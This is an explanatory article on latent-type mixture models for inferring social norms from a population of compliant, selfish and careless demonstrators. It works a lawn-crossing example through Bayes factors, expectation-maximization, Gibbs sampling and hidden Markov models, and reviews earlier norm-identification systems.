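# Learning norms from a mix of compliant, selfish and careless demonstrators: latent-type mixture models

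## Why does it matter who is following the norm?

Latent-type mixture models are statistical models for learning a social rule by watching people, some of whom do not follow it. Each person, or each stretch of one person's behaviour, belongs to one of a few hidden types, such as compliant, selfish or careless, and the model estimates the rule and the types together. The models are part of a wider effort to have machines learn from people's behaviour what is expected of them, since many of these expectations are unwritten. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care home, where a new member of staff or a new robot has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks.

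A demonstrator is a person or agent whose behaviour the learner uses as evidence, whether or not they mean to teach. An episode is one observed stretch of behaviour, such as a walk or a car journey. A norm is a rule, shared in a group, that sorts behaviour into permitted and not permitted. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) write a norm as a function that takes the history of what somebody has done and returns 0 for compliance and 1 for violation. It is still physically possible to violate a norm. In the simulated communities that Li and colleagues built, for example, an agent can make a forbidden move, and a public sanction follows.

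A norm also differs from a preference. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, treat a desire as belonging to one person and a norm as constraining everyone in the same setting. In their opening example, a diner at a cafeteria in a foreign country walks the length of the room to return a tray. The diner may like returning trays, or a norm may require it. Then a second diner leaves a tray behind, so either there is no norm or the second diner has ignored it. Tan and Ong asked 200 people similar questions about two stories, one with trays and one with litter. Participants' average belief that the norm existed fell after someone broke it and rose again when an onlooker objected.

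Language models are much worse at this sort of inference. The strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without breaking the community's hidden norm in 55.3% of trials. The models struggled mostly with finding the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0% when it had to work the norm out and 90.7% when the researchers told it. The models' beliefs improved most after sanctions for their own violations, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept wrongly believing that the norm forbade certain moves while other agents made 173 of those moves unpunished. The test was also fairly easy, with scripted neighbours and immediate, visible sanctions. Li and colleagues leave more varied behaviour to future work.

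### Compliant, selfish and careless

People break rules for different reasons, and those reasons matter to anyone trying to learn the rule. Driving research has distinguished between them for decades. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, argued that errors and violations may have different psychological origins and call for different remedies. *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* (2024) sets out the vocabulary that grew out of this research. A violation is a deliberate departure from safe practice, an error is a planned action that misses its aim, and a lapse is a failure of attention or memory. Violations and lapses need not go together. Drivers over 65 score lower than middle-aged drivers on violations but higher than young drivers on lapses of attention, according to studies cited in *Assessing Risky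 Driving Behaviours of Chinese Drivers Aged 55–65 Years* (2025).

The three types of demonstrator are compliant, selfish and careless. A type is a hidden category that determines how a demonstrator responds to the norm, so each type is defined by how the demonstrator's behavior would change if the norm disappeared.

A compliant demonstrator follows the norm when there is one, even when that is inconvenient, and otherwise does whatever is convenient. Compliant people still slip occasionally. A selfish demonstrator takes the convenient option whether or not a norm forbids it. The label describes how someone responds to the norm, not their character, since somebody rushing to a sick child behaves the same way. A careless demonstrator doesn't pay enough attention for the norm to determine what they do, so they sometimes take the convenient option and sometimes don't, whether or not there is a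 norm.

Only compliant people's behaviour depends on the norm. Watching a purely selfish walker for a year could teach an observer a good deal about the walker's taste for short cuts, but nothing about whether the group permits them. Even compliant behaviour is informative only when the norm and convenience favour different choices. If the permitted route is also the quickest, everybody takes it. This is why Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan have their simulated agents infer norms from apparent violations of self-interest. When people repeatedly pass up something they would presumably like, a norm may be the reason.

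### Five walkers and a lawn

Suppose a lawn has a paved path around it, and cutting across the grass saves a minute. There is no sign, and nobody scolds anyone. A newcomer wants to know whether there is a norm against walking on the grass, so they watch five walkers on three walks each, for a total of fifteen episodes. The walkers cross the grass 0, 0, 1, 3 and 3 times.

The standard way to weigh such evidence starts from the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the behaviour actually observed. Dividing the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under another gives the Bayes factor: how many times more probable the data are under the first. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, use exactly this comparison, setting each candidate norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. Their updating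 rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor,

where the prior odds are the odds before the observations and the posterior odds are the odds after them.

Now take the simplest possible model, one without types. If the norm exists, everyone crosses with probability 0.1 on each walk. If it does not, everyone crosses with probability 0.9. Walks are independent. The five walkers made 7 crossings and kept to the path 8 times, so

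- likelihood with the norm: 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁸
- likelihood without it: 0.9⁷ × 0.1⁸ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁹

The Bayes factor is 9 in favour of the norm. Every walk on the path multiplies the odds by 9 and every crossing divides them by 9, so eight walks and seven crossings leave a single factor of 9. A newcomer who began with even odds now gives the norm a probability of 90%.

Then a sixth walker crosses three times. The count is now 10 crossings to 8 walks on the path, so the Bayes factor becomes 9⁸ ÷ 9¹⁰, or 1/81, against the norm. This one walker lowers the newcomer's probability that the norm exists from 90% to just over 1%. Three of the six walkers still take the longer path on all or nearly all of their walks, which would be odd if everybody were fine with crossing the grass, but the model can't take that into account.

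The model loses information by pooling the walks without tracking who took them. Five walkers who crossed 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 times would also produce a Bayes factor of 9, although they would look like a group of wavering people, while the actual data look like two or three distinct habits. Four of the five original walkers did the same thing on all three walks. If all five had shared the observed average crossing probability of 7/15, the chance of at least four being that consistent would be under 2%.

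Both hypotheses fit the lawn data very poorly. If the norm exists, a walker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing on all three walks, yet two of the five did. Without the norm, never crossing is equally unlikely, and two walkers never crossed. A model in which everyone tosses a fair coin before each walk gives the fifteen episodes a likelihood about 700 times higher than the norm hypothesis does. A Bayes factor can't show that both hypotheses fit poorly, because it only compares them with each other.

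The assumption behind the numbers 0.1 and 0.9 was common, though it may look like a straw man. Cranefield and colleagues reviewed earlier methods for identifying norms and found that they were based on the assumption that norms are almost always kept or almost always broken.

### Why simple repairs fall short

If the learner follows the majority instead, adding one walker can change the norm it infers. Cranefield and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, which counts behaviour A as the norm if A is more common than behaviour B in the same context. On the lawn, this gives "keep off" with five walkers (8 of 15 walks) and "cross" with six (10 of 18). Counting each walker once, by their usual habit, gives three to two for "keep off" with five walkers and a tie with six.

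Outside the example, the majority's behaviour can be a very poor guide to the rule. In 2023 Tesla was training its driving software on video of human drivers, with no code that made the car stop at stop signs. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that, according to the head of the software team, only 0.5% of people stop at them. Tesla had to train the system specially to obey the signs, which Elon Musk attributed to regulators. In Britain, 76% of cars broke the speed limit at the free-flowing 20 mph sites in the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), though those sites are few and untypical of 20 mph roads.

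A law is not automatically a norm. *Excessive speeding now commonplace on UK roads*, a press release from the RAC, a British motoring organisation, reports a survey in which 55% of drivers agreed that road users have a culture of finding it acceptable to break the speed limit. A newcomer who concluded that the group tolerates 25 mph in a 20 mph zone might therefore be right about the norm even though that speed is illegal, but counting speeding cars can't show whether they are.

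The majority rule can also infer norms that don't exist, because it mistakes mere regularities for norms. Everyone may walk round a patch of grass simply because it is muddy. A more sophisticated learner can make the same mistake. In a simulation by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, learners came to believe in a nonexistent norm against moving about when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it seldom got that dirty and nobody had occasion to move about in those conditions.

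Another fix is to remove the violators and learn from everyone else. Some methods assume this has already been done. Li and colleagues note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers forbidden states and actions from demonstrations, relies on experts who abide by the constraints. Selecting these experts requires knowledge of the constraints.

In the lawn example, the newcomer can become nearly certain that there is a norm or that there isn't, depending on which of the same five people they exclude. If they suspect a norm and exclude the two original walkers who always cross, the remaining three made 1 crossing and kept to the path 8 times. The Bayes factor is then 9⁷, or nearly 4.8 million to 1 for the norm. If they think the lawn is open to all, they might instead exclude the three who mostly keep off, as eccentrics who like the path. The remaining two made 6 crossings,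 and the Bayes factor is 531,441 to 1 against the norm.

A milder repair keeps every demonstrator in the data and treats each violation as random noise. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners assume that all other agents know the norms and plan to comply with them, but choose actions with some randomness, so that better actions are more probable. This worked well for most of the norms tested, but failed for one that obliged a farmer to pay a cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often did not manage it, so the learners often wrongly decided that the norm did not exist. After 300 steps, their average confidence in it was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that better learners should distinguish an unintended failure to comply from the absence of a norm.

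Allowing for more noise can make the learner infer a norm where none exists. Suppose the crossing probability under the norm goes up from 0.1 to 0.4, to make room for the habitual crossers, while the probability without a norm stays at 0.9. The behaviour of the six walkers now favours the norm by about 500 to 1. But on a different lawn, with no norm, suppose every walker crosses on two walks out of three and takes the path when the grass is wet. Each of these walkers multiplies the odds of a norm by (0.4/0.9)² × (0.6/0.1), or about 1.19, so fifty of them would favour a norm by nearly 5,000 to 1. With the original value of 0.1, each would have counted 9 to 1 against it.

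A single noise level has to cover both the rare slips of people who mean to comply, which could happen to anyone, and the habitual violations of people who don't, which recur in the same person. No single number describes both, so the learner needs a way to represent that some walkers respond to the norm and some do not.

That requires knowing which walkers are which. A walker who crosses three times is a violator only if the norm exists. If it does not, that walker is sensibly taking the short cut, and the newcomer has to explain why two others never cross. The newcomer therefore needs to know the norm to tell who complies, but also needs to know who complies to find the norm, because only the compliant walkers' behaviour depends on it. So a learner has to use the same fifteen walks to weigh guesses about the norm and the walkers' types together.

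## How are the norm and the types learned together?

A newcomer can consider the norm and the types together without deciding which type each walker is. For each candidate norm, the newcomer works out how probable a walker's behaviour would be if that walker were compliant, and how probable it would be if the walker were selfish. They average the two probabilities, weighted by how common each type is, then multiply the averages for all the walkers to get the likelihood of everything they saw under that norm.

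### The mixture likelihood

For any number of types, the formula is

L(n, π, θ) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ P(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ, n, θₖ)

- n is the candidate norm, and "no norm" is one of the candidates.
- i numbers the demonstrators, k the types, and t the choices that one demonstrator makes.
- πₖ is the mixing weight of type k, the share of demonstrators that it accounts for. The weights add up to 1.
- sᵢₜ is the situation that demonstrator i faces at choice t, and aᵢₜ is what they do in it.
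- θₖ stands for whatever describes the behaviour of type k, such as how often it crosses the grass.

The innermost product multiplies the probabilities of one demonstrator's choices, assuming the choices are independent once the norm and the type are fixed. The sum averages over the types because nobody observes them. The outer product multiplies the results across demonstrators.

Each demonstrator has their own type, but all of them share one norm n, so evidence about the norm can build up across people. A norm may also change what people want. Participants in Tan and Ong's experiment thought a diner was more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm of returning trays. A mixture model can allow for this by letting θₖ depend on n.

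Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, traces most of the unusual features of these models to the fact that the likelihood is a product of sums. If the types were known, each sum would shrink to a single term, and estimating the rest would be easy. But the sums also let the newcomer learn the norm and the types together, instead of needing each to find the other. There are 32 ways to label five walkers as compliant or selfish, and the likelihood averages over all of them using only five sums. For fifty walkers, there are about 10¹⁵ ways, and the likelihood needs only fifty sums.

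### The lawn with two types

Suppose that half of all walkers are compliant and half are selfish. If there is a norm against crossing the grass, compliant walkers cross with probability 0.1 and selfish ones with probability 0.9. If there is no norm, everyone crosses with probability 0.9, since compliant people then do what is convenient. The probabilities of a walker's three walks are:

| Crossings | Norm, compliant | Norm, selfish | Norm, average | No norm |
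|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.365 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 0.365 | 0.729 |

The five walkers crossed 0, 0, 1, 3 and 3 times, so

- likelihood with the norm: 0.365⁴ × 0.045 ≈ 8.0 × 10⁻⁴
- likelihood without it: 0.001² × 0.009 × 0.729² ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁹

The Bayes factor in favour of the norm is about 167,000, compared with 9 in the model without types. The sixth walker, who crosses three times, roughly halves the 167,000 to 84,000 (a factor of 0.365/0.729). Without types, the same walker divided the odds by 729. Habitual crossers are now only weak evidence against the norm, because half of all walkers would cross habitually even if there were one.

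The model can also distinguish two groups that looked identical before. Five wavering walkers who crossed 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 times would give a Bayes factor of only 39.

However, a figure like 167,000 mostly reflects how badly the rival hypothesis, that everyone crosses nine times in ten, explains two people who never cross. Suppose there is also a careless type, which crosses with probability 0.5 whether or not there is a norm, and the three types are equally common. The two non-crossers could then be careless walkers in a world with no norm, and the Bayes factor falls to about 20 with five walkers and 11 with six. That is still decent evidence for the norm, and the sixth walker still weakens it only a little. But if the no-norm hypothesis also included a simple preference for the path, with half of the walkers crossing one time in ten, its predictions would be identical to those of the original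 norm hypothesis, and the Bayes factor between the two would be 1.

### Expectation-maximization

In the example, the shares and crossing rates were given. A learner usually has to estimate them too, and the standard method is expectation-maximization (EM). Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave the method its name and general form. As they point out, others had already proposed it many times for special cases. Several statisticians had used it for mixtures around 1970. One of them, Hasselblad, reported that the likelihood always went up in practice, but none of them proved it.

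EM treats the types as missing data. The newcomer could estimate the crossing rates by counting if they knew who was compliant, and could make a good guess at who was compliant if they knew the crossing rates. EM starts from a guess at the rates and the share of each type, then alternates between these two tasks.

**The E-step** (for "expectation") computes the responsibilities. The responsibility rᵢₖ is the estimated probability that demonstrator i belongs to type k, and it comes from Bayes' rule:

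rᵢₖ = πₖ fₖ(i) ÷ Σⱼ πⱼ fⱼ(i)

Here fₖ(i) is the probability of everything that demonstrator i did, if they are of type k. On the lawn, with the norm in place, the table gives these responsibilities for the compliant type:

- never crossed: 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 0.9986
- crossed once: 0.081 ÷ (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9
- always crossed: 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.729) ≈ 0.0014

**The M-step** (for "maximization") holds the responsibilities fixed and looks for the settings that maximize

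Q(n, π, θ) = Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ [log πₖ + log fₖ(i)]

This is the log-likelihood that the learner would have if the types were known, except that each walker counts partly under each type. The weights appear only in the first term. Maximizing that term, subject to the weights adding up to 1, makes each weight the average responsibility for its type. The crossing rates appear only in the second term, and the best rate for a type is its share of the crossings divided by its share of the walks. One pass therefore gives:

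- compliant share: (0.9986 + 0.9986 + 0.9 + 0.0014 + 0.0014) ÷ 5 = 2.9 ÷ 5 = 0.58
- compliant crossing rate: (1 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.0014) ÷ (3 × 2.9) ≈ 0.908 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.104
- selfish crossing rate: (1 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.9986) ÷ (3 × 2.1) ≈ 6.092 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 0.967

The two types' crossings add up to 7 and their walks to 15, as they should. The likelihood has risen from 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.23 × 10⁻³. Further passes raise it to 1.50 × 10⁻³, where it levels off with a compliant share of 0.60 and crossing rates of 0.112 and 1.

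Green also describes a cruder version that assigns each demonstrator to the single most likely type. In the lawn example, it would classify three walkers as compliant and two as selfish, with crossing rates of 1/9 and 1. This is close to the EM answer because only one walker's type is in real doubt. If more walkers' types were in doubt, the cruder version would lose more information.

The M-step takes more computation when the behaviour is richer. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) applies EM to paths across a grid, where the types want different things but the same squares are off limits to everyone. A path's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so the M-step can't estimate the reward weights by simple counting. It adjusts each type's weights in small steps, according to the gap between the features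 of the observed paths and those expected under the model, with each observed path weighted by the type's responsibility for it.

### Why the likelihood never falls

The proof rests on Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. For any positive responsibilities that add up to 1,

log Σₖ πₖ fₖ(i) ≥ Σₖ rᵢₖ log(πₖ fₖ(i) ÷ rᵢₖ)

The left side is demonstrator i's contribution to the true log-likelihood. The E-step sets the responsibilities to make the two sides equal at the current settings. The right side, summed over demonstrators, differs from Q only by a term that the M-step doesn't change, so raising Q raises this sum by the same amount. The left side can't be lower than the right, so the total log-likelihood rises by at least as much.

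Dempster and colleagues proved this for missing data of any kind. Their proof requires each M-step only to improve Q, not to maximize it, so it also covers small adjustments like those of Shah and colleagues.

They also showed that the speed of EM depends on how much information is missing. In their worked example, which sorts 197 animals into four categories, each step cut the remaining error to about 13% of its previous size. EM should be fast on the lawn, where the types are nearly clear from the walks, and slow where compliant and selfish people behave much alike.

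### Why the starting point matters

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can still fail to reach the maximum. Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, showed that EM converges to the estimate with the highest likelihood if the likelihood has a single peak and is smooth enough. Otherwise, under fairly general conditions, EM is guaranteed only to approach points where the likelihood is flat, which may not be the highest.

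EM can easily get stuck in the lawn example. If the newcomer starts both types at the same crossing rate, every walker's responsibilities equal the mixing weights. The M-step then gives both types the overall rate of 7/15, and further iterations change nothing. The likelihood of this solution is about 1/48 of the best one.

A more tempting mistake is to assume that compliant people never cross and start their crossing rate at zero. The walker who crossed once then can't be compliant, so the E-step never assigns a crossing to the compliant type, and its rate stays at zero. EM ends with crossing rates of 0 and 0.77 and a likelihood one fifth of the best.

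The usual advice for mixtures of bell curves, given in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. But according to *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016), EM with random starts can fail with high probability, and the number of runs needed for a reasonable chance of success can grow exponentially with the number of components. This should matter less with two or three types of demonstrator than with twenty.

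EM can get stuck more badly on the norm itself than on the crossing rates. Suppose the newcomer watches all six walkers, keeps the original shares and rates, and starts from "no norm". Under that hypothesis both types cross at 0.9, so the E-step sets every responsibility to 0.5. The M-step then compares the two hypotheses with those responsibilities held fixed. Under the norm, each of the 18 walks scores the average of log 0.1 and log 0.9, whether or not the walker crossed, for a total of −21.7, compared with −19.5 under "no norm". EM therefore stays with "no norm", although the full likelihood favours the norm by 84,000 to 1.

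If there are only a few candidate norms, the learner can avoid this by running EM separately under each one and comparing the final likelihoods. Shah and colleagues avoid it by adding forbidden squares one at a time. At each step they recompute the sum over types for every candidate square and add the one that most raises the full likelihood, stopping when the gain becomes too small. On the lawn, this scoring would find the norm at once if it allowed for violations. But Shah and colleagues consider only squares that no demonstrator entered, so a single selfish walker would rule out the grass.

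### The Bayesian version

EM returns a single best setting of the model, which can be overconfident. In the lawn example, it estimates the selfish crossing rate as exactly 1, based on six walks by two people. If one of them took the path the next day, the model would assign zero probability to that person being selfish. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a prior distribution for every unknown and ends with a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of norm, types, shares and rates.

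Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give each candidate norm its own prior probability and multiply these to get the prior for a set of norms. Newcomers in their simulations begin with a low probability for every set except the empty one. Each extra candidate doubles the number of possible sets, so the agents approximate the posterior over sets by handling each norm separately.

The usual prior for the mixing weights is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over shares that add up to 1. *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models* (Grün and Malsiner-Walli, 2022) uses a symmetric one with a single parameter, γ. When γ is 1, every division of the population among the types is equally probable before any demonstrations are observed. When the weights are updated, γ acts like a number of imaginary demonstrators added to each type.

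Crossing rates can have Beta distributions, which serve the same purpose for a single probability. For the lawn, a reasonable choice is Beta(1, 9) for the compliant type and Beta(9, 1) for the selfish type. These distributions have means of 0.1 and 0.9, and each has about as much weight as ten imaginary walks.

Giving the types different priors also helps keep their labels from switching. Swapping the names of two types along with all their parameters doesn't change the likelihood, so with K types it has K! equally high peaks. Grün and Malsiner-Walli recommend the same prior for every type when nothing is known to distinguish them, but a norm learner knows that the compliant type is the one that responds to the norm. Green warns that even when a label has a real meaning, the estimated groups don't automatically come out in the right order, so an analyst still has to check which estimated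 type is which.

No choice of prior gives a simple formula for the posterior of a mixture, so the usual approach is to draw samples from it. Gibbs sampling does this by redrawing one group of unknowns at a time, given the current values of all the others. *On choosing mixture components via non-local priors* (2016) sets out the cycle for counts with Beta and Dirichlet priors. The lawn needs one more step, for the norm:

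1. Draw a type for each walker, using the responsibilities as probabilities.
2. Draw the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, after adding the number of walkers now in each type to γ.
3. Draw each type's crossing rate from its Beta distribution, after adding that type's crossings and walks on the path.
4. Draw the norm, with probabilities proportional to its prior times the likelihood.

Suppose γ is 1, the norm is in place, and step 1 labels the first three walkers compliant and the other two selfish. The shares then come from a Dirichlet(4, 3) distribution, with a mean compliant share of 0.57. The compliant crossing rate comes from Beta(2, 17), with a mean of 0.105. The selfish rate comes from Beta(15, 1), with a mean of 0.94, so it no longer reaches 1. After many cycles, the fraction of draws that include a norm estimates its posterior probability.

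Step 1 uses the same responsibilities as the E-step. EM keeps them as fractions, while the Gibbs sampler draws a single type, which can change from one cycle to the next.

Like EM, the sampler can get stuck on a norm. At the original crossing rates and with those labels fixed, step 4 would favour the norm by nearly 4.8 million to 1, just as if the newcomer had excluded the two habitual crossers. That overstates the evidence because it treats one of 32 possible labellings as certain. Summing over the types before drawing the norm brings the odds back to 167,000 to 1 and makes it easier for the sampler to move between norms.

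Grün and Malsiner-Walli tested Gibbs sampling on three blood measurements from each of 145 adults. The true groups were known, because doctors had classified each adult as having no diabetes or one of two kinds. The researchers drew 30,000 samples and discarded the first 5,000, which might still have reflected the starting point. The model was given the number of groups but not who was in them, and it put 86% of the adults in the right group.

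### What a full posterior adds

With a full posterior, uncertainty about the norm also affects the judgement of each person. Suppose the newcomer starts with even odds on whether the norm exists and on whether a walker is selfish, and has seen only one walker, who crossed three times. If the norm exists, this walker is almost certainly selfish (99.9%). If it doesn't, the crossings are no evidence of the walker's type, and the probability stays at 50%. The same three crossings also lower the probability of the norm to one third. Averaged over both cases, the probability that the walker is selfish is only 67%, whereas a learner who had already settled on the norm would put it at 99.9%.

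Uncertainty about the crossing rates matters even more. The Bayes factor for the five walkers falls from 167,000 to about 440 with the Beta priors above, equal prior weight on every possible mix of types, and, if there is no norm, one shared crossing rate with a Beta(9, 1) prior. Most of the drop happens because the crossing rate under the no-norm hypothesis can now be lower, which fits the data better. Adding the sixth walker raises the Bayes factor to about 560, even though this walker crosses every time. Another person with a fixed habit is further evidence against a single shared crossing rate, and only the norm hypothesis allows for two rates.

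The learner also has to act on the posterior. Some of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents comply with every norm whose probability is above a threshold, which makes sense when a violation would have serious consequences. Others draw a set of norms at random from their posterior, follow it for a while, then draw again. They therefore try more kinds of behaviour, which can be useful while they are still unsure of the norms.

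### How long does a type last?

So far, each walker has kept the same type on all three walks. That suits people with settled habits, but not someone who normally keeps off the grass and cuts across once because a child is ill. For that case, the model can draw a new type for every episode. The sum over types then moves inside a product over episodes, which e numbers:

L(n, π, θ) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₑ Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ P(aᵢₑₜ | sᵢₑₜ, n, θₖ)

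Cranefield and colleagues use this kind of model. For each observed path through a network, an agent makes a new decision about whether to comply, with a fixed probability of complying. If it complies, it picks at random among the routes that respect the norm and lead to its goal. Otherwise it picks at random among all the routes to its goal. An agent that decides not to comply is closer to careless than to selfish, since it doesn't seek out the forbidden route. Shah and colleagues also give each path its own type.

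In the lawn example, each walk is one episode with one choice. If the norm exists, the probability of crossing on any walk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The likelihood of eighteen walks by six walkers is therefore 0.5¹⁸, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the Bayes factor falls from 84,000 to about 1,100.

The missing factor of 76 comes from people's consistency. If a walker's type stays the same, their first crossing makes it 90% probable that they are selfish, so the probability that they cross again rises from 0.5 to 0.82. After a second crossing, it rises to 0.89. The probability of all three crossings is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365. If types change with every walk, the first crossing doesn't help predict the next, and the probability is only 0.5³ = 0.125. Each of the five consistent walkers therefore multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.365 / 0.125 = 2.92. The walker who crossed once multiplies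 it by 0.36, and 2.92⁵ × 0.36 is about 76.

Knowing which walker took each walk can also weaken the evidence for the norm. For the five wavering walkers, the Bayes factor for the norm is 6,400 if types change with every walk, but only 39 if they stay the same, because hardly any of these walkers behave consistently like either type.

Between these extremes, a type can persist for a while and then change. In a hidden Markov model, the type on each walk depends on the type on the walk before, through a table of transition probabilities. Suppose that walkers on the lawn have a 10% chance of changing type between one walk and the next, and that the walker who crossed once did so on the first or last walk. The Bayes factors are then:

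| How long a type lasts | Five walkers | Six walkers |
|---|---|---|
| One walk | 6,400 | 1,100 |
| 10% chance of changing between walks | 132,000 | 55,000 |
| All three walks | 167,000 | 84,000 |

The order of the walks now matters. If the single crossing came on the middle walk, the six-walker figure would be 36,000 instead of 55,000, because that crossing would require either one slip or two changes of type.

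EM still works when types can change. The E-step uses the Baum-Welch algorithm to compute the probability of each type at each moment, and of each pair of types at neighbouring moments. The M-step estimates the probability of changing from one type to another as the expected number of such changes divided by the expected number of chances to change from the first type.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, built a learner of this kind for animals whose aims change within an episode. Earlier methods often assumed one aim per episode. In one test, a simulated traveller heads for a goal but has a 30% chance of changing its plan whenever it hits a barrier, and may give up and go home. The switching model predicted the traveller's moves better than a rival in which aims drift gradually. This is unsurprising,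 because the traveller was designed to change its aims abruptly. The switching model also did better on real mice exploring a labyrinth, which is stronger evidence that sudden changes are worth modelling.

If a camera records walks across the lawn but can't identify the walkers, the learner has to treat every walk as if a new person took it. In the example with six walkers, this loses the factor of 76.

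## Which systems infer explicit norms from a population that sometimes breaks them?

The first systems that inferred norms from observation each learned from either punished violations or obedience. Those that used violations needed many of them, while those that used obedience failed when anyone disobeyed. Mixture models made it possible to use both kinds of evidence. All of these systems try to infer an explicit norm, such as "never enter this square", which a person can read and check.

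### Punishment or obedience

A system that learned from punishment detected a sanction, such as a shout or a fine, and then searched the preceding events for its cause. Cranefield and colleagues, who include Bastin Savarimuthu, give his earlier work as the typical example. The learner had to recognize a reprimand before it knew any of the norms, which is plausible because people can tell that somebody is shouting angrily without hearing the words. But the method had few sanctions to learn from in a group that mostly complied, and it would have learned nothing on the lawn, where nobody scolds anyone.

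*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented in 2013) describes a system that learns norms from obedience. The system observes an agent, infers its goal and generates every other plan that would have reached the same goal. It starts with a list of every possible obligation and removes any that an agent fails to fulfil. It marks places that agents could have passed through but avoided as potential prohibitions, and permanently removes a place from consideration after a single visit.

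One violation could therefore delete a real norm permanently. On the lawn, the walker who crossed once would have been enough to remove the prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi also proposed a more tolerant version, which counts how often agents avoided a place, divides by how often they entered it, and accepts the prohibition if the ratio is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1, this is the majority rule. The five walkers give a ratio of 8/7, which passes, and the sixth brings it down to 8/10, which fails. Changing the threshold changes which crowds lead the learner to accept the prohibition, but the method still doesn't model why people differ.

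### Compliant and indifferent travellers

Cranefield and colleagues replaced the threshold with a probability model. Their agents travelled through a network of places, and the learner considered six kinds of norm, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

- visit a certain place at some point, or never visit it
- after one place, go straight to a certain other place, or don't
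- after one place, visit a certain other place eventually, or never

Cranefield and colleagues updated the odds of each candidate norm separately, against the hypothesis that there are no norms. Dividing a total probability of 1 among the candidates would make little sense, because different norms can have identical effects and so are not mutually exclusive. For example, if travellers can get from a to d only through b or c, forbidding b after a amounts to requiring c after a.

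The probability of an observed path combines two ways of choosing it:

P(path | norm) = c × (share of norm-respecting plans that contain the path) + (1 − c) × (share of all plans that contain the path)

Here c is the compliance rate, the mixing weight of the compliant type. A traveller who doesn't comply is indifferent and picks at random among all the plans that reach the goal.

The lawn shows how much depends on that indifference. There are two routes, so without a norm the system expects people to take each of them half the time. If there is a norm, they keep to the path with probability (1 + c)/2 and cross with probability (1 − c)/2. Each walk on the path therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 1 + c, and each crossing multiplies them by 1 − c. If c is 0.5, the five walkers' fifteen walks give

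1.5⁸ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.2,

or 5 to 1 against the norm. The system finds nothing odd in people taking the long way round, because it expects indifferent walkers to do so half the time anyway.

The formula can also give more weight to plans that people would prefer. Suppose walkers who ignore the norm choose the short cut nine times out of ten, which makes them selfish instead of indifferent. Each walk on the path then multiplies the odds by 1 + 9c, while a crossing still multiplies them by 1 − c. The odds in favour of the norm after the same walks are now about 6,500 to 1. Cranefield and colleagues used equal weights in their experiments, but expected realistic weights to help the system find norms faster.

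The other weakness is that the compliance rate, c, is a fixed input. If the learner in the weighted example assumes that 99% of walks are compliant, every crossing divides the odds by 100, which leaves odds of about a million to 1 against the norm. A bad guess for c can therefore give the wrong answer even when the data are good. The learner could instead estimate c from the same walks, with EM or a prior. The best-fitting value here is 0.48, close to the 0.5 assumed above, and the Bayes factor at that value is about 6,600.

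### What a reprimand adds

A selfish walker's behaviour is no evidence about the norm, because it would be the same without one, but other people's reactions to it can be evidence. Cranefield and colleagues gave their learner three probabilities for these reactions: that somebody notices a violation (0.99), that they then punish it (0.99), and that somebody punishes a traveller at any given step for private reasons unrelated to a norm (0.01). The learner can't tell punishment for a violation from punishment for private reasons.

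If a candidate norm forbids a step, the probability of a reprimand after that step is 0.98 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't, so a reprimand multiplies the norm's odds by 98. If nobody objects, the odds fall by a factor of about 50. A reprimand after a step that the norm allows doesn't change the odds, because something else must have caused it.

Under these settings, seven crossings that nobody objected to would shift the odds against a norm on the lawn by a factor of about 800 billion. That is far too much where people may be too polite to object. If only a fifth of violations draw a reprimand, a reprimand still multiplies the odds of a norm by 21, but an unpunished crossing multiplies them by only 0.8. One reprimand and six unpunished crossings would then favour the norm by about 5 to 1. A learner that doesn't know how readily people object should probably estimate this rate too.

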